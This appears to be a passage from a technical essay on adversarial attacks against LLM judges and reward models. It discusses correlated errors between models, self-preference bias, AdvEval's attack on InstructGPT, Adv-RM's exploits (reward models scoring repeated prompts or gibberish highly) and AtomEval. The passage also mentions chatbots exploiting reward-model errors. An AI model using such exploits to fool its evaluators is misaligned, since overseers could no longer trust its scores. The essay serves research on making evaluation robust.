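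If the judge makes as many mistakes as the victim, then v equals j, and half of their disagreements are the judge's mistakes, no matter how many errors they share. This matches the limit Dorner and colleagues proved for judges no better than the model they assess.

### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice tests from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others, but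 the gap is large.

Models from the same company shared more errors, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. More accurate models also shared more errors. On Helm, one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model added about 5 points, more than sharing a company did, but on HuggingFace the company mattered more. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

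Rating text is a different task from answering multiple-choice questions. In the study's closest test of it, 20 models rated how well résumés suited job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand and measured each model's error as the difference between its rating and theirs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65, and sharing a company made no clear difference. The true correlation is probably lower, because any mistake in a hand rating shifted every model's measured error in the same direction.

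*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity between models with a kappa (κ) that adjusts for accuracy, since two accurate models will often agree just by being right. Observed agreement is calculated from the probabilities each model gives to the possible answers, and chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. For two models that are right 80% of the time on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65%. If they agree on 75% of questions, κ is 0.28. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even though the study compared only models from different developers.

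A stronger judge is still worth using, but it helps less than its accuracy suggests. If a judge is wrong about 10% of texts and shares half of those errors with the evaluator under attack, the search misses the evaluator's errors on 5% of texts. If a better judge is wrong about 5% and shares 70% of its errors, the search misses 3.5%, a drop of only 30% even though the judge's error rate halved.

### The attack on InstructGPT

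Similarity between the judge and the victim matters most in AdvEval's test on InstructGPT, its strongest victim. Chen and colleagues attacked InstructGPT on 50 DailyDialog items, with GPT-4 and PaLM 2 combined as the gold evaluator. The attack succeeded on 24% of items for R+ and 84% for R−. Attacks on the other victims averaged 92.2% and 93.7% success on the same dataset, with no R+ rate below 76%. With 50 items, the 24% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so chance can't explain the R+ gap.

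Chen and colleagues conclude that InstructGPT is more robust to R+ attacks, but the result may also be due to the judge being too similar to InstructGPT. OpenAI made both InstructGPT and GPT-4, so GPT-4 might mark down some of the same good replies that InstructGPT does. If PaLM 2 rated such a reply 90 and GPT-4 rated it 40, their mean would be 65 and the attack would fail.

The R− result makes this less convincing. Two similar models should also overrate many of the same bad replies. That would have lowered the R− rate too, but it stayed at 84%. Similarity could explain both figures only if the models shared their errors about good replies much more than their errors about bad ones.

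Leniency explains both figures more simply. An R+ success is possible only if the victim's score is below 60. If InstructGPT gives 60 or more to nearly every fluent reply, it will rarely underrate a good one but will often overrate a bad one, so its leniency doesn't make it robust. Baichuan-7B showed the same pattern on questions.

The change of judge may also account for part of the drop. In the main dialogue experiments, PaLM 2 alone judged replies it had written. Chen and colleagues don't name the model that wrote the replies for the InstructGPT test, but if it was PaLM 2, adding GPT-4 to the gold evaluator would have reduced the effect of any self-preference. They could have measured this by using the combined judge on one of the earlier victims, such as UniEval, with the same 50 items.

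InstructGPT's scores on the 38 items where the R+ attack failed would show whether leniency is the right explanation. If most of the scores were above 60, it probably is. If many were low, people could rate the ten lowest-scored replies for each item. With three raters per reply, that would take 1,140 ratings, or 9.5 hours at 30 seconds each. If people liked many of these replies, the judge missed the victim's errors.

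### Do judges favour their own text?

Early studies of self-preference often counted how many times a judge preferred its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that this count doesn't separate bias from real differences in quality. A strong model comparing its answers with a much weaker model's may correctly prefer its own every time.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a judge gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family by about as much. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.

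The cause is less clear. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether judges simply favor text that is predictable to them. Its measure of self-preference equals 1 when there is none. Among the most predictable outputs, the measure was still 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions. The bias was stronger for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the bias, since a judge may both identify and overrate a text because it would have written something similar.

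Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no self-preference of this kind in a controlled experiment, reported in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. They had judges score selections that models had made, so that writing style couldn't affect the result. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after the researchers allowed for quality and severity. Judges did give higher scores to a selection labelled as their own and lower scores to one labelled as another's, whoever had made it. AdvEval's judge sees no such labels, so any self-preference there must come from the text itself.

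A judge can also favour models that merely resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without a reference solution. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Overall, judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They say this doesn't establish that similarity causes the higher marks.

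Chen and colleagues could have measured self-preference in their own setting without any human ratings. PaLM 2 and GPT-4 would each write 50 replies to the same conversations, and each would rate all 100. Suppose the average scores are:

| | PaLM 2's replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 as judge | 82 | 74 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 76 | 80 |

PaLM 2 scores its own replies 6 points higher than GPT-4 does, and GPT-4 scores its own 6 points higher than PaLM 2 does. Neither better writing nor leniency could produce this self-preference, because better writing by one model would raise both judges' scores for its replies, and a lenient judge would score both models' replies higher. At 0.4 cents a rating, testing for this pattern would cost less than a dollar.

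### A judge from another company

The simplest remedy for self-preference is to have one company's model write the candidates and another company's model judge them. This adds almost no cost. Using a different model from the same company isn't enough, because *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that judges favor answers from their own model family.

This does much less to reduce errors that the judge shares with the victim. In Kim and colleagues' data, models from different companies still shared far more errors than chance would produce. If the victim is a language model, the judge should also come from a different company than the victim, which would exclude GPT-4 when the victim is InstructGPT.

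### A mixed panel

A panel of judges from several companies reduces self-preference in proportion to the number of judges. If one of four judges gives its own text 10 extra points, the panel's mean rises by 2.5 points. The panel also removes errors that only one member makes, but not those that most members share.

A standard formula turns a panel of k judges, whose errors have an average correlation of r, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

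k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the nine judges was 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine misjudged the same 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At that correlation, any number of similar judges would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent ones (1/r, where r is the average correlation). *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. Such errors may help explain why the panel in the 2026 safety audit did so badly.

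Judges may also share a standard that people don't. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had models describe their own behaviour in a questionnaire, then had people and a panel of three model judges rate samples of that behaviour. On responsiveness, which covers how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The judges came from three companies, and none rated its own company's models. Contreras calls the result suggestive because the difference was only just significant and appeared on one trait out of five. If the result holds up, agreement between judges wouldn't reveal that their standard differs from people's.

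At the price per rating that Sunkavalli paid, each extra judge adds about $125 to a search of 30,000 candidates. A tester could also require every judge to rate an R+ above 70. That would remove many false successes, but it would also reject real ones whenever any judge made the same mistake as the evaluator under attack.

### A separate judge for the final scores

One judge can guide the search while a second judge, whose scores the generator never receives, decides whether the final texts count as successes. The search then cannot select for the second judge's own errors. Rating 100 final texts eight times each would cost about $3.

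The benefit depends on how much the two judges' errors have in common. In the earlier example of 300 equally good candidates, the first judge overrated the winner by 31 points after eight ratings, and 27 of those points were bias. If the final judge's bias is just as variable and has a correlation of 0.39 with the first judge's, it will overrate the winner by about 11 points. If the biases are independent, it won't overrate the winner on average. Liu and colleagues' experiment is a warning about the worst case, because misleading answers fooled GPT-4.1 even though it had played no part in the training.

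The final judge also has to come from a different company than the generator, or self-preference will affect the final scores. A team shouldn't keep changing the search until the final judge's scores show a high success rate, because the team itself would be selecting for that judge's errors.

Bukharin and colleagues separated the two roles when they attacked reward models. Their final judges disagreed widely about the attack on Llama-Nemotron 70B, so a single final judge may not be enough.

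### Disagreement between reward models

Adv-RM doesn't use a large judge. It guides the search by the gap between the scores of the reward model under attack and a second reward model. The errors it found were often blatant. Skywork-Gemma gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to responses without punctuation.

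In a simulated setting, Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models that differed only in their random seeds and compared their disagreement with a gold reward model's scores. The correlation between disagreement and gold scores was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from the attack. A tester could therefore use a large gap between two models to find suspicious texts, but not to rank ordinary ones.

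The language model that writes the responses doesn't score them, which removes direct self-preference. Shared errors remain the main weakness, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss a bad response if all the reward models overrate it. Still, people found that most of the attacks on Nemotron 340B had worked, even though Nvidia made both that model and the second scorer used against it.

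Adv-RM also tested whether the errors it found were useful for training. The researchers added about 1,000 of the bad responses to the victim's training data and repeated the attack, which no longer worked after two rounds of this. In the simulated setting, chatbots trained with the new reward model reached slightly higher gold scores and were less prone to exploiting its errors. These results are better evidence that the errors were real than a success rate alone, because mislabelled responses would probably not have helped. But the new reward model may still have errors that the attack missed, since the search can't find those that the second scorer shares.

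The whole procedure took 672 hours on A100 graphics processors, compared with 224 for ordinary training. The 672 hours include training the attacker and retraining the reward model. A test without the retraining would take less time, but still a lot for testing a single evaluator on 100 items.

### Checking one claim at a time

Another approach is to replace the overall rating with narrower questions. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for attacks on fact-checking models. The attacker rewrites a false claim so that the fact-checker no longer rejects it, but the rewritten claim must stay false in the same way. In one example, the original claim dates a 2007 film to 2010. A language model changed the year to 2007, which counted as a success under the usual metric, although the fact-checker was right not to reject the corrected claim.

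AtomEval splits the original claim into small facts, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any important details such as a date or a negation. An inference model then checks whether the rewritten claim still implies each fact, and fixed rules check details such as dates and quantities. An attack counts only if the fact-checker is fooled and every fact survives:

valid success rate = (number of rewrites that do both) / (number of claims attacked).

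The effect was sometimes very large. When Mistral-7B attacked by leaving out details, it fooled one fact-checker on 294 of 375 claims, but only one of those 294 rewrites kept the original claim. A similarity limit would still have accepted 120 of them. In a different attack on another fact-checker, the check reversed the ranking of two models. Mistral-7B had a higher raw success rate than GPT-4.1 (90% vs. 57%) but a lower valid success rate (15% vs. 52%).

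Two experts labelled 400 of the rewrites, and AtomEval's decision matched theirs on 87.5%. Without the step that splits claims into facts, accuracy fell to 69.5%, mainly because AtomEval accepted too many invalid rewrites. A model trained on human annotations split claims correctly 94% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1 with only a prompt, so this approach requires some annotation work for each new kind of text.

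In AdvEval, a similar check could compare each fact in a summary with the article. Self-preference would have little effect, because the check gives no credit for fluent wording, and it should catch the summary that changed Jo's name to Qiu. The check and the victim could still share errors if the victim also relied on an inference model. The check would also need further testing before it was safe to optimise against. The experts rejected 19% of the rewrites that AtomEval accepted, even though Cen and colleagues' attackers wrote each rewrite in one attempt, without feedback. The check would help much less with dialogue, since a reply like "I have never had it" can be true and still be a poor answer from a waiter.
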